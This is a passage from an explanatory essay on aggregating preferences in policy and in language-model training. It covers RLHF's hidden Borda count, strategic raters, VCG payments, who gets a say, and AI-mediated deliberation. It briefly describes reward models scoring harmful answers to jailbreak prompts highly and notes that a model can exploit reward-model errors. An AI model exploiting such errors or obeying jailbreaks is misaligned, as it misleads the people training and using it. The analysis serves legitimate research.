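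The programme ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than otherwise similar ones. But indigenous households also benefited much more, and once the researchers accounted for this, the implied weight on them was about one sixth lower than on others. The finding that the policy favoured them less than its ranking suggests is fairly robust, but the finding that it put less weight on them than on others depends on how consumption is measured. When the researchers measured it in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, the implied weight on them was higher than on others.

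A limited budget can't explain the ranking, because the payments cost nearly the same for every household in the sample. Prejudice is harder to rule out. If a policy discriminates by race and the analyst leaves race out, the estimates may show a preference about income instead, so Björkegren and colleagues recommend including any characteristic that might be a source of bias. Unmeasured need can also mislead the analyst. If a policy favours hungry households because they are needy, the analyst might conclude that it places a special value on food.

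The programme also ranked households before anyone had measured who gained most, so its designers may have had mistaken beliefs about the benefits. They built the poverty score by statistically predicting which households were poor, so indigenous households may have ranked higher simply because being indigenous helped to predict poverty, without anyone deciding how much their welfare should count. Algorithms can have implied values of this sort too. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that training a model to maximise accuracy amounts to choosing a welfare function in which correct predictions are the benefit and everyone has equal weight.

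Björkegren and colleagues accept that the values a policy implies may differ from those its designers intended, and see this as a reason to inspect the implied values. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, they found that residents' priorities were broadly similar to the programme's, except that residents favoured indigenous households. In a later summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), they suggest that a local organisation could audit a proposed vaccine allocation this way and bring the results to a public hearing. An audit can also reveal a reform's side effects. When Mexico revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households rose to slightly above that on others, but the extra weight on low-income households shrank by more than half.

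## Training language models on pooled ratings

Like the Mexican cash programme, a language model trained on human ratings can imply values that its designers may never have chosen. Raters disagree about which answers are good, and training has to turn their conflicting ratings into a single way of answering. Training therefore works as a learned mechanism in which the raters are the participants, their choices are the reports, and the model's behaviour is the outcome for everyone who uses it.

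The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers pool these choices and fit a reward model, a program that can score any answer, normally with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to the version they started from, since otherwise it would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the behaviour that this training aims for:

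$$\pi^{*}(y\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,y)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to request *s*, *r* is the answer's score, and λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is small, the top-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

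### A Borda count nobody chose

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters differ in ways that the reward model's input doesn't capture. They call these differences hidden context, which covers who the rater is, which instructions they followed and whether they were paying attention. They proved that when comparisons are unlimited and evenly spread, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, whatever the source of the differences.

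Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. An answer's Borda score is the sum of its win rates against the others.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Answer a is most people's favourite and beats each other answer by 60 to 40, but b gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to c. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that raters would choose b over a 58% of the time, but only 40% do. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, training with λ = 1 makes it produce b 51% of the time and a 38% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it produces b 95% of the time.

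The result depends on c, an answer that every rater considers worse than b. Without c, a wins by 60 to 40. Developers can therefore change the winner by changing which answers they ask raters to compare, even if they add only bad ones. An and Du warn that adding near-copies of an existing answer can have the same effect.

Whether b is the wrong winner is open to debate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar result in an example where five people choose a colour, and calls it counterintuitive. But 40% of raters rank a last and nobody ranks b last, so a company that wants to avoid annoying its customers might prefer b. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also points out that the Borda count has strong guarantees, including that it never overrules a unanimous preference.

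Another reply is that real data look different from the data in the theorem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison. This offers limited reassurance, because the only recorded majority for each pair is then one person's opinion. If a different random rater labels each of the three pairs above, a wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and b wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. A reward model that learns from many similar requests would average out some of this randomness, but it would then be pooling different raters again.

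### When the hidden vote matters

Pooling does little harm if raters differ only by random error and the errors follow the same pattern for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that under roughly these conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their average benefit to people.

Pooling ratings can cause problems when one group cares much more than others about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Suppose reading the information wastes time worth 1 unit of benefit for each of 80 well-off students and gives each of 20 poorer students 10 units. Including it produces 200 units of benefit and loses 80, but students prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches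 the chatbot to leave it out.

If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, leaving it out would be best for the group, but everyone would make the same choices as before, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. They also note that ignoring the strength of preferences has an advantage, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

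How much the choice of rule matters depends on how people disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people who compared kidney patients, like the food charity's stakeholders, differed mostly in the strength of their preferences. But 2,387 people who compared language model answers often wanted opposite things. Combining preferences is therefore harder when training chatbots than it was for the food charity.

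In practice, reward models also can't give every answer an arbitrary score, which can make things worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* considers reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose each answer has two features. For 60% of raters, an answer's value is the sum of the two. The other 40% dislike the first feature and ignore the second. Three answers have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the first group ranks them in that order and the second group in reverse. The best fit to the pooled choices puts a positive weight on the first feature and no weight on the second.

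A fourth answer has features (−0.01, 0.02). Every rater slightly prefers it to the third answer, but the reward model gives it a lower score because the model uses only the first feature. Asking raters to compare the two answers directly hardly changes the fit, because their features are so similar that any reasonable weights would give them almost the same score. In Rawat's simulations of a six-answer version, collecting more data made the failure more common, until the model contradicted the unanimous preference every time. The loss is tiny in this example, but a rule that can contradict a preference everyone shares is hard to defend as a summary of what people want.

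### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores. Developers can use a wide spread as a sign that raters disagree, or would disagree, about an answer.

They tested the idea on comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had published. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion a rater used. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher than the safe one.

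| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a spread of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was safe but no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. Predicting a spread of scores for each answer did not help by itself, and using the average of that spread made the model easier to fool. Judging each answer by the low end of its range did improve the results, because it penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. The researchers tested only the scoring and did not train a chatbot with it. Developers who know which question each rater was answering could fit two reward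 models and decide openly how to combine them, so the spread is more useful when nobody recorded which question that was.

### Choosing the rule openly

Developers can also pick the aggregation rule themselves. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the maximal lottery, which chooses an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would win more than half of the votes against it. In the example with three answers, it always picks answer a. In a three-way cycle with equal majorities, it picks each answer a third of the time.

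A related method, Nash learning, treats training as a contest between two language models for raters' votes and looks for a model that no rival can beat. Such methods can handle cycles in majority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that a cycle must exist when no answer beats all the others, and that no set of scores can represent one. Rawat cites a proof by Gölz and colleagues that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for people's average benefit, while a single reward model does worse.

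Following majorities would not help the students who need a Pell Grant, because they would still be outvoted 80 to 20. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise total benefit on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor, such as what each person would get from a model that picked answers at random. They proved that this amounts to giving extra weight to exactly the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the data from 2,387 people, maximising the total without a floor left some people worse off than random choice would, and so did ordinary pooled training. Adding the floor prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and most of the reduction came from accommodating a small number of people. The method also requires a separate estimate of each person's preferences, which developers can't make if they have pooled the data anonymously.

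### Raters who exaggerate

So far we have assumed that raters report their preferences honestly. In the example with three answers, a loses because its supporters truthfully rank b above c. If just over a third of them, 21% of all raters, claimed to prefer c to b, the score of b would fall from 1.4 to 1.19, and a would win with 1.2. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that some opportunity of this kind is unavoidable, but the Borda count makes this one easy to find.

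A single rater can also gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, here called Hana and Ivan. Hana cares only about how detailed an answer is, and Ivan only about how clear it is. The program estimates how much each rater values each feature and chooses the answer with the highest total benefit.

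| | Detail | Clarity | Total if Hana is honest | Total if Hana exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Hana is honest, the first answer wins and each of them gets 0.5. But she can pretend to dislike clarity as much as she likes detail by always picking the vaguer of two equally detailed answers. The program then calculates that the first answer is worth nothing to her and chooses the second. Hana gains 0.25 and Ivan loses 0.5.

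Kleine Buening and colleagues studied a method that fits each rater's preferences separately, which lets a rater claim to care enormously about something. They proved that in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In ordinary pooled training, a rater's influence is limited by how many comparisons they label, so one person among thousands could do far less damage.

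Wojtowicz and colleagues found a limiting case in which pooled training gives raters no reason to lie. It requires that raters never contradict themselves, that people later ask the same questions as in training, and that the language model chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. On average, the model then affects people as if it had picked a rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. Suppose a rater likes answer *a* best and prefers *b* to *c*. Falsely ranking *c* above *b* would only make the model choose *c* more often when the alternative is *b*.

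The two results are compatible because they involve different uses of the scores after fitting. A false vote slightly shifts one predicted probability if the model follows those probabilities, but it can change the winning answer if training pushes the model towards the single highest-scoring one. A small λ therefore produces a model that scores better but also brings back the reason to lie.

### Using the median, and what it costs

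Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any training method under which nobody ever gains by lying can, in the worst case, deliver at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is 1%. This is because such a method may have to follow one fixed rater whatever the others want, or choose between two fixed answers that nobody likes.

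Their own method avoids this limit by assuming more about the problem and allowing raters to gain slightly by lying. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, and takes the median for each feature. If five raters put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on detail, the average and the median are both 3. If the last rater instead claims a weight of 50, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. Because the estimates contain errors, the method picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result across a range of plausible weights for each rater.

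The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This guarantee requires each rater's comparisons to cover the full range of things the language model might learn to do, because a lie could push the model anywhere in that range. The guarantee also requires that a rater's benefit be a weighted sum of known features and that training can adjust each feature independently. The last condition is hard to meet because, for example, a longer answer usually has more detail and takes more time to read, whatever the training method.

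If *n* is the number of comparisons per rater and *d* the number of features, the guaranteed limit on the loss of average benefit grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding raters reduces the first part, because the median gets closer to the average, but increases the second. To keep the second part constant while doubling the number of raters, developers need four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. The extra factor of *k* applies even when all raters agree. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller.

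The median makes exaggeration ineffective, but it also ignores strong minority preferences because it cannot distinguish them from exaggerated ones. If 80 students put a weight of −1 on information about Pell Grants and 20 put a weight of 10 on it, the average is 1.2 and the median is −1. The guarantee that the median approaches the average as more raters are added does not hold when opinions are this lopsided.

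### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make exaggeration unprofitable while still letting strong preferences count. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to other decisions, people pay for the losses they cause others. Suppose Hana's and Ivan's benefits are in dollars. If Hana exaggerates, she changes the answer from the one Ivan would have chosen, and he loses $0.50. She pays that amount, which is more than the $0.25 she gains. If she is honest, the first answer wins and Ivan loses nothing, so she pays nothing.

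*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines such payments with learning from comparisons. It applies this method to an electricity market in which a grid operator pays households to change when they use heating or washing machines. Most people can't name the exact cost of doing their laundry at night, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer. The program chooses informative questions, estimates each household's costs from its own answers, and picks the cheapest combination of schedules. It then pays each household according to how much it saves the others.

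With *K* comparisons per household, three errors shrink in proportion to 1/√*K*: the most anyone can gain by lying, the most an honest household can lose by taking part, and the amount by which total costs exceed the minimum. Landolt and colleagues assume that costs are weighted sums of known features, that honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known level of consistency, and that money can compensate people for any inconvenience.

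These assumptions fit laundry better than language models. A developer would have to put a dollar value on each rater's interest in how a chatbot discusses religion, then bill the raters who changed the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, so they designed a method without them. Many paid raters may also have no wish to steer the model and just want to finish quickly, and charging for influence doesn't make them more careful. Rawat mentions older schemes that may be more suitable. They pay people according to how their answers relate to those of others, and can reward honest judgement even when nobody knows the right answer.

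### Whether raters are voters

All these proposals treat raters as voters, or at least as people whose preferences ought to count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this is only one of three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to judge themselves. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decision binds the company.

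Developers have differed in how much they let raters use their own judgment. In the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tested how often applicants for the rating work agreed with them, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classifies OpenAI's approach as extension and Anthropic's as evidence.

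If raters only stand in for the designers, it is no objection that they fail to represent the public, and a minority opinion among them is simply a mistake. Social choice theory then looks like the wrong standard. I would be too quick, however, to drop the Borda result along with it, 

because it applies to any unrecorded difference between raters. If two teams read the company's instructions differently, pooling their choices can produce a winner that the company would not have picked.

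Coyne proposes separating the questions. The company can decide a chatbot's tone, since the chatbot is its own product. Whether a word is offensive depends on what the community thinks, so a representative sample should supply the evidence. Knowledgeable raters should check whether a medicine's dosage is correct. For political controversies, such as whether the chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election, Coyne favours giving a representative group real authority. Each question would have its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. Somebody still has to decide how much each question counts in the final score, and Coyne acknowledges that this choice raises the same problem.

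The distinction also shows how a company can misrepresent its ratings. If it screens out raters who disagree with it and then presents the result as the public's judgement, it shifts responsibility onto people who had no control.

Elections are an imperfect comparison for other reasons too. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how elections differ from training on ratings, and how the differences change the meaning of well-known theorems. As An and Du summarise the argument, an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers and changes while developers are still collecting ratings. They conclude that the impossibility theorems are useful warnings here but don't settle what is possible.

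A more basic objection is that many ratings may not express preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up a preference on the spot. They argue that developers should check for this before asking how to combine the ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the errors do not simply cancel out. But removing raters also changes whose views count, and a group that found the questions confusing could be excluded entirely.

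It is often hard to tell how developers now make these choices. Coyne finds that they tend to justify them only in part, or not at all, in their technical reports. Developers are increasingly replacing many of the human raters with a language model that compares answers, sometimes by applying a written list of principles called a constitution. Rawat reports that this has matched human ratings on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost. It moves the main decision from choosing raters to choosing principles, which the company usually does itself.

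The hidden vote remains when an AI judge makes the comparisons. If the judge applies one principle to each comparison, and developers pool the results without recording which principle it used, the fitted reward model ranks responses by a Borda count with the principles as voters. Each principle's vote is weighted by how often the judge applies it.

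## Whose values the learned rules counted

When a company writes the principles for an AI judge, it is clear whose values count in training. In other cases, it depends on whose behaviour or opinions became data, how much weight each person was given, and who set the options people could choose from.

| Case | Who supplied the data | Affected but not asked | How people were weighted | Who chose the options |
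|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution game | Online workers in the UK and the US | Nobody in the game | One vote each | Researchers |
| Simulated taxes | Nobody; programs stood in for workers | Taxpayers | By income rank, down to zero for the richest | Researchers |
| Common resource | Online players in the UK and the US | The players, who had no say in the objective | Every unit kept counted equally | Researchers |
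| Kidney exchange | 289 online workers | Patients, donors and surgeons | Equally | Researchers, after a survey of 100 people |
| Food donation | Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors | The people who ate the food | By group, with 46% for staff | The charity and the researchers |
| Mexican cash programme | Officials, through their ranking of households | The households | By the weights that best explain the ranking | The government |
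| Language models | Paid raters | Most users | By number of comparisons labelled | Developers |

The last column varies least. Koster and colleagues describe the choice of rival mechanisms as one way for people to keep control of the process, but the researchers make that choice. Voters can pick the better of two rules even if they think neither is good. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reviews which found that most participation in AI projects starts after the main design decisions, and that it usually informs or consults people without giving them control.

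The gaps in the third column also follow a pattern. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports interviews with 18 people who organise participation in machine-learning projects. The organisers typically prioritised a system's intended users, such as doctors using a diagnostic tool, and found it harder to involve people affected indirectly, such as the patients. They also relied heavily on organisations they already knew to find participants, much as the food project reached its participants through the charity.

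### The argument from votes to values

The redistribution study gave its participants the most direct say, since they voted on the rules themselves. Koster and colleagues argue that this spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective for each problem. If a rule wins the vote, the thought goes, it is aligned with the values of the people it is for. That conclusion needs four premises:

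1. People can judge rules they have lived under.
2. Their votes express their values.
3. When people disagree, the majority should settle the matter.
4. The people who voted are the right ones to ask.

The game supports the claim that people can judge rules from experience. After every round, players saw what all four had contributed, what each would have received under an equal split, and what the referee paid. They could see how a rule treated the others as well as themselves. The display may have tilted their judgement a little, because it labelled the equal split "original project earnings", so a referee who followed the strict egalitarian rule would have appeared to do nothing.

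But the ten-round game could show only effects that appeared within ten rounds. If a tax discourages people from training as nurses, voters may not notice for years. The kidney respondents had never experienced the rule their answers produced. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that anyone who trusts people to know what is good for them has to explain cases in which they seem to vote against their own interests, such as Brexit. Supporters of Brexit would dispute that description. The premise that people know what is good for them is safest when the effects of a rule come quickly and fall on the voters, as they did in the game.

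### What the votes measured

Koster and colleagues tested which differences between two games predicted a player's vote. The table gives each predictor's t-statistic, which measures how clearly its effect stands out from chance. A value above about 2 or below −2 would rarely arise by chance.

| Rival of the learned rule | Payout relative to endowment | Payout in coins | Group's total contributions |
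|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.70 | 1.93 | −0.30 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.70 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.50 |
| Rule trained on rational players | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

Payout relative to endowment was the only predictor that mattered against all four rivals. The preprint also calls it the strongest predictor in every comparison, but payout in coins has the larger statistic in two.

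"Relative to endowment" need not imply a judgement about fairness. A player's endowment never changed, so dividing her payout by it only rescales the payout. When the researchers added the group's inequality or the other players' payouts, the models fitted the votes less well.

After voting, players answered seven questions comparing the referees. All the answers except the one about leniency predicted votes, including those about fairness, encouraging collaboration and benefiting the majority. The belief that a referee would be better for the player individually was by far the strongest predictor, with a t-statistic of about 26. Koster and colleagues conclude that people voted mostly, but not exclusively, out of self-interest.

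People who have just voted may adjust their questionnaire answers to fit their vote, but the payout data came from the games themselves and support the same conclusion. There is also some evidence that players had other motives. When choosing between the learned rule and the libertarian or liberal egalitarian rule, players favoured the learned rule more than their payouts and the group's contributions could explain, and their questionnaire answers accounted for part of the difference.

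The voting lottery gave players a reason to vote honestly, but because the vote affected their pay, an honest vote could just be a vote for more money. The simulated voters used in training responded only to their own payouts, so the network could never win one player's vote by treating another fairly. Any fairness in the rule is a by-product of competing for the votes of four self-interested players.

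Suppose Lena plays ten rounds like the example in the redistribution section, where the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins and the others each give all 4 of theirs. Each round, the libertarian rule pays the richer player 8.0 coins and each poorer player 6.4, while the liberal egalitarian rule pays the richer player 3.9 and each poorer player 7.8. According to the researchers' voting formula, there is a probability of over 99% that Lena would choose the libertarian rule as the richer player, and the same is true of the liberal egalitarian rule if she were a poorer one. Chance decided which role each player got, so if her vote reverses with her role, it is hard to see it as expressing what she thinks a just rule would be.

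The votes are still useful evidence, because a good rule should serve people's own interests, among other things, and voters know a lot about those interests. The result supports the claim that many players expected to do better under the learned rule, which is weaker than the claim that the rule matched their values. Votes would be better evidence of people's values if they voted before learning their endowments, or chose a rule for a group they would not join.

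### Whether the majority should decide

One defence of majority rule is that larger groups make fewer mistakes. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of picking the better of two rules, and they err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

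Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never satisfy the theorem's original assumptions. The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer, which is awkward for people who favour voting because they doubt there is one. The redistribution votes fit the theorem especially badly. If Lena and a richer player each vote for whatever pays them more, they are answering different questions, so counting their votes does not pool their knowledge.

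A majority can also gain at a minority's expense. Suppose one rule pays four players 12, 12, 12 and 0 coins, and another pays each of them 9. Both pay out 36 coins, but the first wins by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, known as the tyranny of the majority, but argue that it is less acute in their game. They chose endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, so majority rule gave more power to the players who started with less.

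The reply works for taking from a rich few to help a poorer many, but it fails when the minority is the disadvantaged group, like the students who need information about Pell Grants. Even in the game, the richer player was protected by the ability to stop contributing, not by the vote itself. The mechanism trained on rational players neglected that player and lost votes because the player stopped contributing. A patient waiting for a kidney has no such protection, because they have nothing to withhold.

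Koster and colleagues mention possible remedies without endorsing them. The training objective could combine votes with a constraint that encourages fairness or protects particular groups, much as laws protect minorities. A hard constraint that every player receive at least 5 coins would exclude the payouts of 12, 12, 12 and 0. A soft one would subtract a penalty for low payouts from the number of votes, so a popular enough rule could still win. Protecting a group also requires knowing who belongs to it. The researchers didn't collect players' personal information, so they could not have checked whether the learned rule was unpopular with, for example, older people.

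*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI, goes further and argues that developers should first set non-negotiable constraints, then represent people's preferences only within them. It accepts that this would rule out a vast array of preferences people actually have. This would protect minorities if the constraints are good, but it gives great power to whoever writes them. Letting people vote was supposed to relieve researchers of the responsibility for making such choices.

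Another remedy is to change how votes combine. A rule that considers only the worst-off player would choose 9 coins for everyone. A lottery weighted by votes would choose the unequal payouts three times out of four, so the fourth player would receive 2.25 coins on average instead of nothing. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies the idea of proportional representation to language models. In elections for several seats, proportional rules give a group of like-minded voters seats in proportion to its size. Proportionality is easy to achieve when a city is choosing ten equally expensive projects and a fifth of the residents want different ones from the rest, because that fifth can have two of the ten. It is much harder with a single tax schedule, which applies to everyone.

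### Which people to ask

The redistribution players came from two online work platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They needed a free half hour and had to answer within a time limit, and the researchers excluded games with missing data from their analysis. This selection doesn't matter much for learning how people play the game, but it matters more if someone cites the result as what "people" prefer. Rawat makes the same point about language models, arguing that training on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise for society's preferences.

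Reweighting can correct some of the imbalance. If people over 65 make up 5% of raters but 20% of the population, each of their ratings can count four times as much, and everyone else's slightly less. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) examines whether making ratings demographically representative brings a model's behaviour closer to criteria chosen by a representative panel. But reweighting assumes that the older people who took part resemble those who did not, and older people who label chatbot answers for money may not be typical of their age group.

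A representative sample can still be drawn from the wrong population. Suppose 100 people fish in a lake, and 60 of them vote for a larger catch. Another 200 people live on the shore and don't fish, and 150 of them oppose the larger catch because it would damage the lake. The proposal wins 60 to 40 among the fishers but loses 190 to 110 among everyone affected. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that the case for a democratic decision is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The redistribution game had no third parties, so this problem didn't arise.

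Organ allocation shows how much the choice of group can matter. According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, a large representative sample of Australians mostly ranked principles of equity highest, such as priority for the sickest or those who had waited longest. Healthcare professionals mostly favoured principles of utility, such as giving the best organs to the young or to those likely to survive longest. In a German interview study, patients and their representatives also gave priority to people with a higher life expectancy.

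*Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* compares patients with 113 healthcare professionals. Patients cared more about a close tissue match, and professionals cared more about whether the recipient had dependents. Professionals also ranked people with no other life-shortening disease above people with a moderate one, while patients did not. For diseases that affect quality of life, professionals favored severe cases over moderate ones more than patients did. The paper suggests that this last difference could be because many of the patients had moderate disease themselves. If so, asking the people most affected brings in their self-interest along with their knowledge, as it did in the redistribution game.

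### Where to draw the boundary

Political philosophers call the question of who should have a say the boundary problem. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes three main answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone subjected to it. The affinity principle, which has fewer defenders, gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. A different approach gives the decision to those with the most expertise.

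These answers give different results for the food charity. Its decisions affect the people who eat the food, so the all-affected principle includes them. The all-subjected principle probably doesn't, since the charity gives instructions to its staff and volunteers but makes no rules for food pantry clients. Affinity might include every resident of Pittsburgh, even those with no connection to the charity. Expertise favours the staff, as do the charity's actual weights.

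The all-affected principle seems the most convincing here, because someone who goes without a meal has more at stake than anyone else. But who is affected depends on the options. For example, a proposal to deliver to a new neighbourhood affects people the existing service doesn't reach. Somebody has to draw up the options before anyone can say who should vote on them, which brings back the question of who chose them.

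Steingrüber and Baum note a different problem with relying on experts, who cannot simply prove that their rule is right because reasonable people disagree about values and about whether questions of value have correct answers at all. Giving everyone affected a say is an attempt to justify the rule politically instead. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either approach is enough by itself and suggest ways to combine them. For example, the public could name the considerations that matter, and experts could add any that were missing or veto unsuitable ones. In a kidney exchange, patients and the public could decide whether future health should count, while doctors corrected mistaken beliefs about skin cancer in remission.

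### Talking before voting

A vote records the opinions people already have. Tacchetti and colleagues say that mechanisms trained on votes lack deliberation, which gives people a chance to hear each other's reasons and change their minds. The redistribution players couldn't talk to each other, and the kidney respondents never heard from a patient.

US kidney policy is a real example of the alternative. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US reformed its kidney allocation system after complaints that it was unfair to some groups. Experts, patients and advocates argued over the trade-offs through many rounds of public consultation and arrived at a formula with ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

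Tessler and colleagues ask whether language models could make deliberation faster. Their main example, which several of them helped build, is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of up to five people each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way. A round takes about 15 minutes.

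According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. Most of the training participants came from an unrepresentative sample with too few people over 65, but the results were similar in a later sample that matched the UK population.

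The Habermas Machine is also a learned mechanism, and it uses predicted ballots much like the food charity's. In tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. So the system still needs a voting rule, which someone has to choose. An earlier version tried several welfare functions, from one that weighted everyone equally to one that considered only the person who disagreed most. Tessler and colleagues warn that welfare functions like these could reward exaggeration. Unlike in the food charity's program, participants see the result and can object to it before the process ends.

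Larger groups may need several stages. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for agreement at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. People could check the statement at every stage. But stages can also let a minority decide the outcome. If a bare majority of six in ten decided at each stage, a view could win with six supporters at six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine looks for statements with broad support, so it should do better than this worst case, but nobody has yet shown how well it works at that size.

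*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. After talking, a group may understand its disagreement better and have good reason to keep disagreeing. A statement that everyone endorses can also be too bland to settle anything, which Tessler and colleagues consider a particular risk in large groups.

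AI can also put people off taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation if AI was involved, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, so experience might change their minds. If it doesn't, a method meant to include more people would systematically lose sceptics. Those who do join still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the bottleneck and explores delegating the discussion to AI representatives. This would save people time but again raise doubts about whether a model can consent for a person.

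### How much power participants have

People can deliberate well and still have no influence on the decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore rank arrangements by how much power an organisation hands over to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the organisation's decision |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it under rules set in advance |
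| 3 | Produces a binding decision |
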